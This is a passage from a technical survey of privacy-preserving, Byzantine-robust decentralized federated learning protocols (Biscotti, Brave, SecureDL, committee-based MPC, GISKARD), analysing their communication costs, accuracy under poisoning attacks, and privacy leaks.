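Shayan, Fung and colleagues (2018), in *Biscotti*, had already built a system without a server. Its peers coordinate through a blockchain, a shared public record that every peer can check. In each round, a lottery gives some peers special roles, and peers that have contributed more to training have a better chance of being drawn. Every other peer

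1. collects random noise from several "noisers" and adds it to its update,
2. sends the noisy update to a group of verifiers, along with commitments to the exact update and to the noise,
3. waits while the verifiers check the commitments, run MultiKrum on the noisy updates and sign the commitments of those they accept,
4. if most verifiers have signed, splits its exact update into shares for a group of aggregators, who publish the sum of the accepted updates.

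The noise has to come from other peers, who commit to it before training starts. Otherwise an attacker with a harmful update of 100 could choose noise of −99. The verifiers would see a harmless 1, but the aggregators would add 100 to the model.

Each verifier sees noisy copies of individual updates, while everybody sees the exact sum, which covers 35 updates by default. The noise therefore never enters the model, and accuracy without attackers was about the same as in server-based learning. However, Shayan and colleagues acknowledge that the published sum has no differential privacy. When they tried to reconstruct images from such sums, they mostly obtained a blurred average of each class instead of individual examples.

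The noise still makes filtering harder. In a test on handwritten digits, 30% of the peers labelled all their 1s as 7s. MultiKrum remained effective when each noisy update had an $\varepsilon$ of 2 or more, but not at 1 or less. These values are for a single round, so the privacy loss over a whole training run is much larger.

A verifier can also see a peer's exact update if all of that peer's noisers collude with the verifier and have committed to zero noise. Shayan and colleagues call this risk negligible with enough noisers. In their largest test, each peer had five noisers and there were 26 verifiers per round. If attackers have a 30% chance of winning each draw, the probability that all five noisers are malicious is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%, and at least one verifier is almost certainly malicious too. A peer that submits 100 updates then has about a one in five chance of exposing at least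 one. With ten noisers, the chance over 100 updates falls to about 0.06%.

In that test, training a digit classifier with 7,850 parameters took 267 minutes on 200 peers, compared with 21 minutes using a server. Shayan and colleagues doubt that the system could handle models with millions of parameters.

### Brave compares updates behind masks

Xu and colleagues designed Brave for peers that face both malicious and curious participants. It adds no noise and has no server. All peers start each round with the same model, train it on their own data and then calculate a trimmed mean of the results. Xu and colleagues state that a curious peer learns nothing about anyone else's model in the process.

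Take six peers, A to F, of which at most one is Byzantine. For one parameter, they hold these values:

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 90 | 14 |

Each peer first publishes a Pedersen commitment to its value by reliable broadcast, so it can't change the value later in the round.

The peers then compare their values in pairs. For B and C, this works as follows:

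1. B draws a random mask, say 40, and sends C the masked value 12 + 40 = 52. C draws 25 and sends B 13 + 25 = 38.
2. Each checks the value it received. The commitment to the other peer's model value, multiplied by the commitment to the mask, must be a valid commitment to the masked value.
3. Each adds its own mask to the value it received, so B gets 38 + 40 = 78 and C gets 52 + 25 = 77.
4. B sends 78 to everyone except C, and C sends 77 to everyone except B.

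In general, if peers $p$ and $q$ hold $w_p$ and $w_q$ and draw the masks $v_{pq}$ and $v_{qp}$, their results are

$$d_{pq} = v_{pq} + v_{qp} + w_q, \qquad d_{qp} = v_{pq} + v_{qp} + w_p .$$

In the example, 78 for C and 77 for B both contain the same total mask, 65. The other peers see that 78 is larger than 77 and conclude that C's value is larger than B's. C must not receive 78, because it could subtract its own value and mask to find B's mask, 40, and then B's value. B must not receive 77 for the same reason.

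The other peers act as witnesses. Each checks the two numbers against the commitments and broadcasts which is larger. Peers accept a result once more than $2f$ witnesses have reported it, so the $f$ Byzantine peers can't get a false result accepted on their own.

This threshold determines how many peers Brave needs. The two peers in a comparison can't be witnesses, which leaves $n-2$. Up to $f$ of those may lie or stay silent, so only $n-2-f$ honest reports are certain. They are enough to get a true result accepted if

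$$n-2-f > 2f, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n > 3f+2 .$$

With one Byzantine peer, the smallest possible network has six members. Each pair then has four witnesses, at least three of whom are honest.

All peers work out the same order from the accepted results: 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 90. They drop the smallest and largest values, which leaves B, C, F and D. These four peers mask their values again, this time with random numbers that cancel in the sum, as in secure aggregation, and broadcast the masked values. Everyone adds these up, gets 54 and divides by four, so the new parameter is 13.5.

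The product of the four original commitments must be a commitment to 54. If it isn't, the peers check each masked value separately and identify whoever sent a false one.

### How well does Brave filter?

Xu and colleagues tested Brave with ten peers, two of them Byzantine. Each peer had 2,000 images, drawn from the same distribution for everyone. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models in per cent:

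| Attack | Digits (MNIST), plain averaging | Digits, Brave | CIFAR-10, plain averaging | CIFAR-10, Brave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.35 | 97.21 | 63.94 | 63.55 |
| Wrong labels | 89.91 | 96.74 | 52.15 | 60.91 |
| Sign flipping | 11.35 | 97.02 | 48.68 | 63.54 |
| Strong random noise | 53.01 | 97.12 | 10.01 | 61.92 |

Under sign flipping, the digit classifier trained by plain averaging was barely better than guessing, while the one trained with Brave lost almost no accuracy. Results were similar with 15 and 20 peers when a fifth of them were Byzantine. With four attackers among ten peers, more than the guarantee allows, training could fail when the attackers used wrong labels.

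These results mainly confirm that the trimmed mean works in easy conditions. The attacks did not include A Little Is Enough or inner product manipulation, and honest peers all had similar data.

Brave also needs a lot of communication. In every pair, each peer sends a result to all $n-2$ witnesses, for a total of $n(n-1)(n-2)$ messages per round, or 720 for ten peers and 970,200 for 100. Each message contains a masked value, a random number and two commitments for every model parameter. Xu and colleagues leave reducing this complexity to future work.

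The paper argues that membership inference is infeasible because it requires a peer's model, and a curious peer sees only masked models and commitments. This argument was not tested with an inference attack.

### Brave's masks cancel

The published equations contradict this argument. A witness receives both $d_{pq}$ and $d_{qp}$, and both contain the same total mask. Subtracting one from the other gives

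$$d_{pq} - d_{qp} = w_q - w_p .$$

The witness therefore learns which value is larger and exactly how far apart the two are. If the peers keep only remainders, the subtraction still works as long as the witness also takes the remainder of the result.

Suppose F, which holds 14, is curious. It follows the protocol and colludes with nobody. It receives 78 and 77 from B and C, so it knows that C's value is 1 above B's. It learns from the other pairs that A's value is 2 below B's, D's is 3 above and E's is 78 above. F now needs only B's value, $w$, to know the values of all five other peers.

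The published sum supplies that number. F knows that the 54 consists of its own 14 and the values of B, C and D, so

$$54 - 14 = w + (w+1) + (w+3) = 3w + 4 ,$$

which gives $w = 12$. The other values are therefore 10, 13, 15 and 90. F has recovered all of them, including A's and E's, which the filter had removed and which never entered the sum.

F can do the same for every parameter, so after each round it has every other peer's complete model. It also knows the model everyone started from, so if a peer took a single training step, F can work out the exact gradient and try to invert it. Brave then protects an honest peer's data no better than sending updates unencrypted.

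Xu and colleagues' privacy theorem assumes curious peers that do not collude, and F meets that condition. The proof fails because it considers each masked message separately. If the masks are completely random, the 78 alone reveals nothing about C's value, and the 77 alone reveals nothing about B's. But the theorem requires that the two messages reveal nothing together, and messages that share a mask do reveal something when compared.

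Xu and colleagues presented Brave again as a conference poster in July 2024. The poster describes the protocol as work in progress and repeats the privacy claim and the test results. It does not correct the comparison step or mention the problem.

Drawing a separate mask for each message would not fix Brave, because the witnesses could then no longer tell which value is larger. A safe version would have to compare the values inside MPC and reveal only which is larger. That takes more computation, and if peers still published every result, everyone would learn the complete ranking for each parameter. Touat and colleagues search for an approximate median inside MPC, which avoids ranking individual peers.

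### Hiding who resembles whom

When honest peers have different data, nearest-neighbour mixing helps a filter by replacing each update with an average of similar ones. The mixing is difficult to do privately. If a server tells participants whose updates to add up, they learn who has similar data. If the server asks for many different sums and sees the results, it can subtract them from one another to isolate individual updates.

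Egger and Bitar designed a server-based protocol to avoid both problems. With $n$ participants, up to $f$ of them Byzantine, it works as follows:

1. The participants share their gradients and calculate distances from the shares, as in BREA.
2. For each gradient, the server picks the $n-f$ nearest ones, including the gradient itself. It does not announce them.
3. The participants add a random mask, which they all know but the server doesn't, to their shares of every gradient.
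4. The server obtains the masked sum of the gradients it picked through private information retrieval. In this technique, the request each participant receives does not reveal which gradients the server wants, but the server can combine the answers into the sum.
5. The server splits the masked sum into new shares and sends them out. The participants remove the mask from their shares.
6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 for every gradient, the participants calculate the distances between the mixed gradients, and the server uses these to run Krum or MultiKrum.

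In step 1, the participants also add shared randomness to their results. In the BREA example, the server could recover the whole parabola $(6-2x)^2$. With the added randomness, it learns only the value at $x=0$, which is the distance.

Mixing also makes Krum safer to use, because its output is now a combination of $n-f$ gradients instead of one participant's raw update.

Egger and Bitar tested the filter with 40 participants, ten of them Byzantine, and divided a set of handwritten digits very unevenly among them. Under inner product manipulation, mixing raised the best accuracy from 45.5% to 60.0% with MultiKrum and from 23.5% to 52.2% with Krum. Under sign flipping, MultiKrum improved from 52.8% to 61.1%. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, MultiKrum reached about 86% without mixing, and mixing made little difference. BREA uses MultiKrum without mixing, so these figures also show what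 its filter loses when participants' data differ.

### What the server can still learn

The privacy guarantee allows the server to learn the distances between the original gradients and between the mixtures. The participants learn which mixtures the server finally selected, although another round of private retrieval could hide this too. To prevent further leaks, the protocol requires $n > 3f$ and $n > 2(z+f)$, where $z$ is the number of colluding curious participants. In the test with 40 participants and ten attackers, up to nine curious participants could collude. Egger and Bitar leave the proofs to an extended version.

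The distances between the mixtures turn out to be redundant. All mixtures contain the same number of gradients, so when the server subtracts one from another, the coefficients $c_k$ of the individual gradients $g_k$ add up to zero. In that case,

$$\Big\|\sum_k c_k\, g_k\Big\|^2 = -\frac12 \sum_{k,\ell} c_k c_\ell\, \|g_k-g_\ell\|^2 ,$$

and the server already knows every distance on the right. It could therefore choose the final update straight after step 2 and retrieve only that, instead of $n$ masked sums. This would be cheaper and would leave fewer sums that could leak.

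Those sums are a risk because the privacy guarantee depends on the server not colluding with any participant. Suppose four honest participants hold 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a fifth holds 10. With $f = 1$, the server picks four values for each mixture. Each honest participant's mixture is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the fifth participant's is 10 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 16. The server normally sees only masked versions of these numbers.

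If the fifth participant gives the server the masks and its own value, 10, the server can work out the first participant's value. The server knows from the distances that the two mixtures differ only in that one contains the fifth participant's value and the other contains the first participant's. The difference between the mixtures is 16 − 6 = 10, so the first participant's value must be 0. With real gradients, the same subtraction reveals every parameter at once.

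Protecting privacy also requires a lot of communication. With $n$ participants and a model with $d$ parameters, each participant's communication is on the order of $dn^2$, compared with $dn$ in BREA. For 40 participants, that is about 40 times as much, ignoring constants.

Egger and Bitar reduce this by shortening the updates. All participants know the same random directions, and each measures how its error changes when the model moves slightly in each direction. In the digit test, participants shared 64 such measurements instead of a gradient with 7,840 entries, and accuracy was similar. To fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, 15 participants needed only five measurements each per round.

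However, the leaked distances reveal more when updates are short. Here, the 15 participants' updates contain five numbers each, or 75 in total. The distances determine everything about the updates except their overall position and orientation. The final result gives the position, so the server is normally missing only the orientation, which takes ten numbers to specify in five dimensions. The server would still have to work back from a participant's five measurements to its training data, which is much harder than inverting a full gradient.

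In a peer-to-peer network, a peer can't simply take over the server's role in this protocol. Every participant knows the masks, so that peer would be in the same position as a server colluding with a participant.

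## Can small committees filter updates for the whole network?

Peers can avoid the leaks in BREA and Brave by running the whole filter inside MPC and revealing only the result. The obstacle is the amount of communication this requires. Peers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and comparing two hidden numbers takes many multiplications.

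A common way to multiply uses random numbers that the peers prepare in advance. Suppose they hold shares of 3 and 4, and also of the random numbers 5 and 2 and their product, 10. Nobody knows any of these five numbers. The peers open the differences 3 − 5 = −2 and 4 − 2 = 2, which reveal nothing because 5 and 2 are random. From these and their shares, they can calculate shares of

$$10 + (-2)\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 5 + (-2)\cdot 2 = 12 ,$$

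the product of 3 and 4. But to open the differences, every peer has to send its shares to all the others. With 100 peers, that is 9,900 messages for one multiplication, and a filter needs many multiplications for every model parameter.

### Every peer in one computation

Ghavamipour, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness*, accept this overhead but choose a filter that needs few comparisons. In their protocol, SecureDL, each peer splits its update into shares for all the others. The peers then use the shares to calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of updates, which is 1 if two updates point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each peer's result includes only updates similar enough to its own, rescaled to the length of its own update.

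For example, a peer with the update $(3,4)$ would accept $(4,3)$, which has a similarity of 0.96, and reject the flipped update $(-3,-4)$. An attacker that sends $(30,40)$ would pass the test, but the protocol would shrink its update to $(3,4)$.

Because each peer uses its own update as the reference, the filter can work even if most peers are Byzantine. In a test on handwritten digits, SecureDL remained accurate with 80% Byzantine peers. However, all honest peers had similar data, and the attacks did not include A Little Is Enough or inner product manipulation. On CIFAR-10, when two of the ten peers attacked by using wrong labels, SecureDL reached 75.1% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for the trimmed mean.

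Total communication grows with the cube of the number of peers, so ten times as many peers exchange a thousand times as much data. On a local cluster, the three main steps took about 0.3 seconds with three peers and 15.9 seconds with 30. These times exclude preparing the random numbers. The implementation protects only against peers that follow the protocol. Ghavamipour and colleagues propose authentication codes to stop Byzantine peers from cheating in the computation. Even with these codes, a single peer could halt the protocol by withholding its shares, because SecureDL needs every share to recover a value.

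The results can also reveal information about individual updates. If one curious peer's filter accepts updates from A, B and C, and a colluding peer's filter accepts only those from A and B, the two can isolate the direction of C's update by subtraction, as with sums over overlapping groups of neighbours. The privacy proof doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that peers learn nothing beyond their results.

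### Drawing a committee at random

The peers can draw a small committee to run the filter for the whole network. Each peer splits its update into shares for the committee members, who calculate the result and send it to everybody. The committee replaces the server, but no single member can read an update or change the result.

This is safe only if few enough members are Byzantine. If a share $p$ of all peers is Byzantine and the network is large, the probability that a random committee of $m$ members has a Byzantine majority is

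$$\sum_{k>m/2} \binom{m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{m-k} .$$

With $p = 0.1$, a committee of five has a Byzantine majority about once in 117 draws, and a committee of 46 has one less than once in a trillion draws. The formula does not contain $n$, so a network of a million peers can use the same committee size as a network of ten thousand.

Committee members must be drawn at random even though Byzantine peers take part in the draw. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which every peer picks random bits and publishes a commitment to them. Once all the commitments are public, the peers reveal their bits, and a public function turns the combined string into a list of members. Without the commitments, the last peer to announce its bits could choose them to get its allies elected. A peer can still refuse to reveal its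 bits if it dislikes the outcome, so a practical system has to limit the damage this causes.

The calculation also assumes that the set of peers the attacker controls is fixed before the draw. An attacker that can hack any peer could wait for the list of committee members and then hack them.

For privacy, the limit on Byzantine peers has to cover everyone who might pool shares, including curious peers, because a curious committee member can combine its shares with those of Byzantine members. If 10% of all peers are Byzantine, another 40% are curious, and all of them collude, about half of a typical committee can pool its shares and reconstruct every update.

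### Turning a server's rule into a committee's rule

Franzese and colleagues designed a general compiler that converts robust rules written for a server into protocols for a committee. These protocols remain secure if committee members or other peers deviate from them. The compiler splits a training round into three functions, which compute an update, preprocess it and combine the results. A server would normally do the preprocessing, such as clipping each update. Here, every peer preprocesses its own update, so the committee has much less work to do on hidden numbers.

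But a Byzantine peer could skip the preprocessing. A peer could prove that it did the preprocessing correctly without revealing its update, but such proofs are slow. Franzese and colleagues noticed that they are often unnecessary. Suppose the preprocessing step clips numbers to between −1 and 1, and a peer submits 0.7. The committee can't tell whether the peer clipped anything, but it doesn't matter, because the peer could have started from 0.7. The robust rule already has to tolerate whatever harm the 0.7 does. The committee therefore needs to check only that the number is in the permitted range.

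This shortcut works if every permitted output is the result of some input, and if that input is easy to find. Franzese and colleagues call the property computational surjectivity and apply it to three rules:

- Robust stochastic aggregation (RSA) uses only signs. For each parameter, a peer submits one bit that indicates whether its own model's value is above or below the shared model's. The committee adds up the bits, so a Byzantine peer has the same influence as any other.
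- Centred clipping limits how far each update can move the model. The committee version clips every parameter separately instead of limiting the update's total length, and each peer submits a parameter as 32 bits.
- FLTrust weights each update by its similarity to a trusted update, which peers compute from a public dataset.

The committee checks that a hidden number $b$ is a bit by calculating $b(1-b)$ and opening the result, which is zero exactly when $b$ is 0 or 1. It can check many bits at once by giving each product a random weight and opening only the weighted sum.

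### What the committee costs and what it reveals

With 10% Byzantine peers, RSA and centred clipping need a committee of 46. FLTrust needs 121 because its committee has to multiply hidden numbers, which requires more than two thirds of the members to be honest. If 10% of the honest members might lose their connections, the sizes rise to 60 and 218.

With 1,000 peers and 100,000 parameters, RSA's aggregation step takes each committee member about 46 seconds of CPU time per round, excluding network time. Each member processes 100 million shared bits in that round. Franzese and colleagues say that training typically takes upwards of 1,000 rounds, which would require about 13 hours of computation at this rate. Centred clipping is about 30 times slower per round, or roughly 16 days for 1,000 rounds, but it needs fewer rounds than RSA and produces a more accurate model.

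The experiments tested the filters separately from the cryptography. With ten attackers among 50 peers, a model trained with centred clipping recognised handwritten letters with about 91% accuracy, almost the same as without attackers. On CIFAR-100, the A Little Is Enough attack lowered accuracy with centred clipping from 48.0% to 32.8%. Because this version clips each parameter separately, the original proof of robustness no longer applies, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

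The protocol hides the updates but adds no noise to the result. Franzese and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model can still leak private data, and they leave differential privacy to future work. Their version of centred clipping also reveals more than the sum of the updates, because the committee publishes a separate total for each bit position. Suppose two peers each hold a two-bit value, from 0 to 3. A sum of 2 could come from 1 + 1 or 0 + 2, but if the low bits total 2 and the high bits total 0, both peers must hold 1. With many peers the totals are less revealing, but they still expose every bit on which all peers agree.

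### A median from yes/no questions

GISKARD, which Touat and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in October, uses the coordinate-wise median, a rule with a proof of robustness. Sorting hidden values would be very slow, so GISKARD finds the median by binary search. For each parameter, every peer compares its value with an announced number, the pivot, and submits a bit indicating whether the value is at most the pivot. If most peers answer yes, the median is at or below the pivot, and otherwise it is above. Either result halves the range that can contain the median.

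Suppose four honest peers hold 3, 6, 7 and 12, and a fifth, Byzantine peer always answers no to push the result upwards. The search starts with the range 0 to 16, and three yes answers are a majority.

| Pivot | Honest peers answering yes | Liar's answer | Total yes | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | no | 3 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | 1 | no | 1 | 4 to 8 |
| 6 | 2 | no | 2 | 6 to 8 |
| 7 | 3 | no | 3 | 6 to 7 |

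The protocol returns the middle of the last range, 6.5. If the liar always answers yes instead, the search ends between 5 and 6 and returns 5.5. The liar can also give answers that fit no single value. Touat and colleagues prove that even then, with one liar among five, the result is always within half a unit of the interval between the second and third honest values, which are 6 and 7 here.

The proof relies on the liar having only one vote. If the liar could share −3 instead of a bit, the first total would drop from 3 to 0 and the search would move to the range from 8 to 16, above three of the four honest values. The committee prevents this with the same bit check as Franzese and colleagues. For −3, the product $b(1-b)$ is −12 rather than 0, so the committee replaces the vote with a 0.

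The search meets the earlier definition of $(f,\kappa)$-robustness, provided that its final range is small compared with the spread of the honest values. Its coefficient is

$$\kappa = \frac{2(n-f)}{\lceil n/2\rceil - f} + \frac12 ,$$

which is about 6.3 for 100 peers, 24 of them Byzantine. No rule can go below 0.46 in that case.

Each extra question doubles the precision but adds another round of counting. In a test with handwritten digits, 100 peers and 25 attackers, training failed completely with six or fewer questions per parameter. With ten, the model was nearly as accurate as without an attack, and more questions did not improve it.

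### A tree of committees

A single committee would have to check a bit from every peer for every question, so its members' work would grow in proportion to the network. GISKARD spreads the work over many committees arranged in a tree. For each question,

1. every peer shares its bit with one of the base committees at the bottom of the tree,
2. each base committee checks the bits it receives and adds them up without opening them,
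3. each committee passes shares of its total to a parent committee, which adds up the totals from all its children,
4. the root committee opens the final count, picks the next pivot and sends it back down.

In step 3, the child committee must hand over its total without learning it or revealing it to the parent. Suppose the total is 7, and two members of the child committee hold the shares 10 and 13, which lie on the line $7+3x$ at $x=1$ and $x=2$. The total is then 2 × 10 − 13. Each member splits its own share again:

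- The first hides 10 with the line $10+4x$ and sends 14 and 18 to two members of the parent committee.
- The second hides 13 with the line $13+2x$ and sends them 15 and 17.

The parent members apply the same formula to what they received. One gets 2 × 14 − 15 = 13 and the other 2 × 18 − 17 = 19. These are new shares of 7, on the line $7+6x$. Real committees have many more members, which lets them detect and correct false shares.

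The bit check works only if fewer than a quarter of each committee's members are Byzantine. If it takes more than $t$ colluders to recover a secret, the shares lie on a curve of degree $t$. Multiplying two sets of shares doubles the degree, as it did with BREA's parabola, so recovering the product takes $2t+1$ correct shares. Correcting up to $t$ false shares takes another $2t$, so the committee needs at least $4t+1$ members. Other protocols can multiply with just under a third of the members Byzantine, but they need more communication.

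A random committee usually has about the same share of Byzantine members as the network, so the network's Byzantine share must also stay below a quarter, with some room to spare. A committee needs roughly 100 members if 10% of peers are Byzantine, and 1,250 if 20% are, to keep its chance of exceeding the limit to at most 1 in 100,000. A tree has many committees that must all stay below the limit, so each one has to be somewhat larger.

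GISKARD draws its tree once and uses it throughout training. This reduces communication, but it gives an attacker plenty of time to hack the members of a particular committee. The security proof does not cover such an attacker.

Touat and colleagues compare three arrangements. For one parameter and one question, the communication grows as follows:

| Arrangement | Busiest peer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
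| All peers compute together | $n^2$ | $n^3$ |
| One committee | $n\log^2 n$ | $n\log^2 n$ |
| Tree of committees | $\log^3 n$ | $n\log^3 n$ |

The tree prevents individual peers from being overloaded, but the network sends more data in total than it would with one committee. The busiest peer's communication grows with $\log^3 n$ if no peer disputes the shares it receives, but Byzantine peers can provoke disputes that raise this to $\log^5 n$ in the worst case.

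### Noise in the counts

The June version published the exact count after every question. Like any exact sum, this count can reveal one peer's answer if all the other peers collude.

The October version adds noise to each count before the root committee opens it. One peer can change a count by at most 1, so the noise doesn't have to grow with the network. With a million peers, the same noise is a hundred times smaller relative to the count than with ten thousand. If each peer instead added noise locally, that noise would have to hide the peer's whole update.

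No member of the root committee may know the total noise, or it could subtract it. Each member therefore draws a small random whole number and shares it in secret, and the committee adds these numbers to the hidden count. If $m$ is the committee's size and up to $t$ members are Byzantine, each member's noise has variance

$$\frac{K}{2\rho\,(m-t)} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of counts in the whole training run and $\rho$ is the total privacy budget, which is smaller for stronger privacy. The $m-t$ honest members alone then supply the full amount, with a variance of $K/(2\rho)$, even if the Byzantine members add nothing.

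A Byzantine member could also ruin the count by submitting an enormous number. To prevent this, members must submit their noise bit by bit, and the committee checks every bit. This limits each contribution to between $-B$ and $B-1$, where $B$ is fixed and must be large enough that an honest member's noise almost never falls outside this range.

### How much data would the busiest peer send?

In a network of a million peers, 1% of them Byzantine, the busiest peer exchanges up to 722 times less data than it would with a single committee. If 20% are Byzantine, the advantage falls to about 14 times, because the committees have to be much larger and a member's communication grows roughly with the cube of committee size. The busiest peer would then handle 3.09 petabytes, compared with 44.4 petabytes for a member of a single committee.

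Touat and colleagues also used their own binary search in the rival arrangements, because ordinary methods for sorting hidden values would have been far less efficient. This makes the comparison of arrangements fair, but it doesn't measure SecureDL or the protocol of Franzese and colleagues as originally designed.

With 10% Byzantine peers and ten questions, the busiest peer exchanges between 392 gigabytes and 1.99 terabytes for a single parameter, depending on the size of the network. Transferring this much data over a connection of one gigabit per second would take between 52 minutes and 4.4 hours. The June version estimated 8.5 to 77 gigabytes for the same task.

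The communication is proportional to the number of parameters. For the digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, each training round would require 3.1 to 15.6 petabytes, which would take about nine months to four years on the same connection. GISKARD makes it feasible to compute one private median across a very large network, but training even a small model this way is far from feasible.

The amounts of data given for a million peers are estimates, since no network of that size was run. For the June version, Touat and colleagues programmed the cryptographic building blocks and measured how much data each one sends. They then calculated how often a whole network would need each block, using formulas where the computation was too large to simulate. The October figures also come from formulas. The delays are estimates from a model of the network.

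### How accurate is the model?

Touat and colleagues tested accuracy by training models with the same binary search on unencrypted updates, so the results show how well the filter works but not whether the full protocol runs reliably. In the tests without noise, 25 of 100 peers were Byzantine, slightly more than the protocol allows, and the peers' data differed moderately. On handwritten digits, the search's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of that of two standard filters under all four attacks. On CIFAR-10, it was up to 2.7 points lower under A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation, which exploit small errors in the median.

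The tests with noise simulated 11,850 peers, 24% of them Byzantine. Under the Fall of Empires attack with $\varepsilon = 100$, GISKARD reached 63.1% accuracy, while two methods with local noise reached 16.0% and 10%, the latter equal to random guessing among ten classes. Adding noise to the counts therefore worked much better than adding it to the updates. But when peers had heterogeneous data, CAF, the filter from CafCor, did better than GISKARD, whose coordinate-wise median tends to discard what only a few peers have learned.

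The tests use 24% Byzantine peers, which is a problem for the tree because almost every committee then has close to a quarter Byzantine members. Only a very large committee stays safely below the limit. Among 11,850 peers, a committee would need roughly 8,700 members for a failure rate of one in 100,000. Committees on the same level of the tree must not overlap, so each level would have room for only one. The tests show how the noisy median behaves under a severe attack, but GISKARD could not save any communication in that network.

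### How much do ε = 10 and ε = 100 protect?

GISKARD's privacy guarantee is peer-level, but its values of $\varepsilon$ are high. With $\varepsilon = 10$, one peer's data can change the probability of an observation by a factor of up to about 22,000. With $\varepsilon = 100$, the factor can reach about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$.

These factors describe rare observations, so they make $\varepsilon = 10$ look weaker than it is. In GISKARD, $\varepsilon = 10$ corresponds to a privacy budget $\rho$ of about 1.55, and $\varepsilon = 100$ to about 51, for $\delta = 10^{-5}$. In the worst case, a peer's participation changes every count by 1. Over the whole run, this shifts an attacker's best measurement by $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations of the noise, which is 1.8 for $\varepsilon = 10$ and 10.1 for $\varepsilon = 100$. An attacker who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would then detect the peer about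 55% of the time at $\varepsilon = 10$ and practically always at $\varepsilon = 100$. Setting $\varepsilon = 10$ therefore gives modest protection against an attacker who knows almost everything else. The 63.1% accuracy, however, comes from the setting with $\varepsilon = 100$, which guarantees practically no privacy.

### Is the noisy median still robust?

Noise in the counts can send the search in the wrong direction, so the result may be some places away from the true median in the sorted list of values. This distance is the rank error. With probability at least $1-\beta$, it stays below

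$$\sqrt{\frac{K\,\ln(2K/\beta)}{\rho}}$$

for all parameters and rounds at once. A modest training run of 100 rounds with 10,000 parameters and ten questions each needs $K = 10$ million counts. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\rho = 1.55$, the rank error can be about 11,300, which is nearly the number of peers in the test.

The guarantee fails well before that point. For the result to stay within the range of the honest values, the rank error plus the number of Byzantine peers must be less than half the number of peers. With 11,850 peers, 24% of them Byzantine, the rank error can be at most about 3,080. The formula gives a larger error at $\varepsilon = 10$, so it guarantees nothing for a run of this size. With the same share of attackers, the network would need at least 43,500 peers for the guarantee to hold.

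The formula describes the error in the least accurate of ten million counts, and most counts are much more accurate. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the typical noise is about 1,800, or 15% of the peers, so the median may still work reasonably well. At $\varepsilon = 100$, the typical noise is about 310 and the rank error is at most 1,970, which is within the limit.

However, these numbers include only honest noise. Touat and colleagues acknowledge that Byzantine members of the root committee can shift each count further, by up to $tB$. Suppose the root committee has 100 members, 24 of them Byzantine. At $\varepsilon = 100$, each honest member's noise has a standard deviation of about 36, and $B$ has to be about 256 so that honest noise almost never exceeds it. The 24 attackers can then shift every count by up to 6,144, twice what a network of 11,850 peers can tolerate. Stronger privacy requires more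 noise from honest members, so $B$ has to grow, which lets the attackers shift the counts further. Larger committees don't solve this, because $tB$ grows roughly with the square root of the committee's size. The formal guarantee therefore needs far larger networks than those in the accuracy tests, or a stricter way to check the noise that committee members submit.
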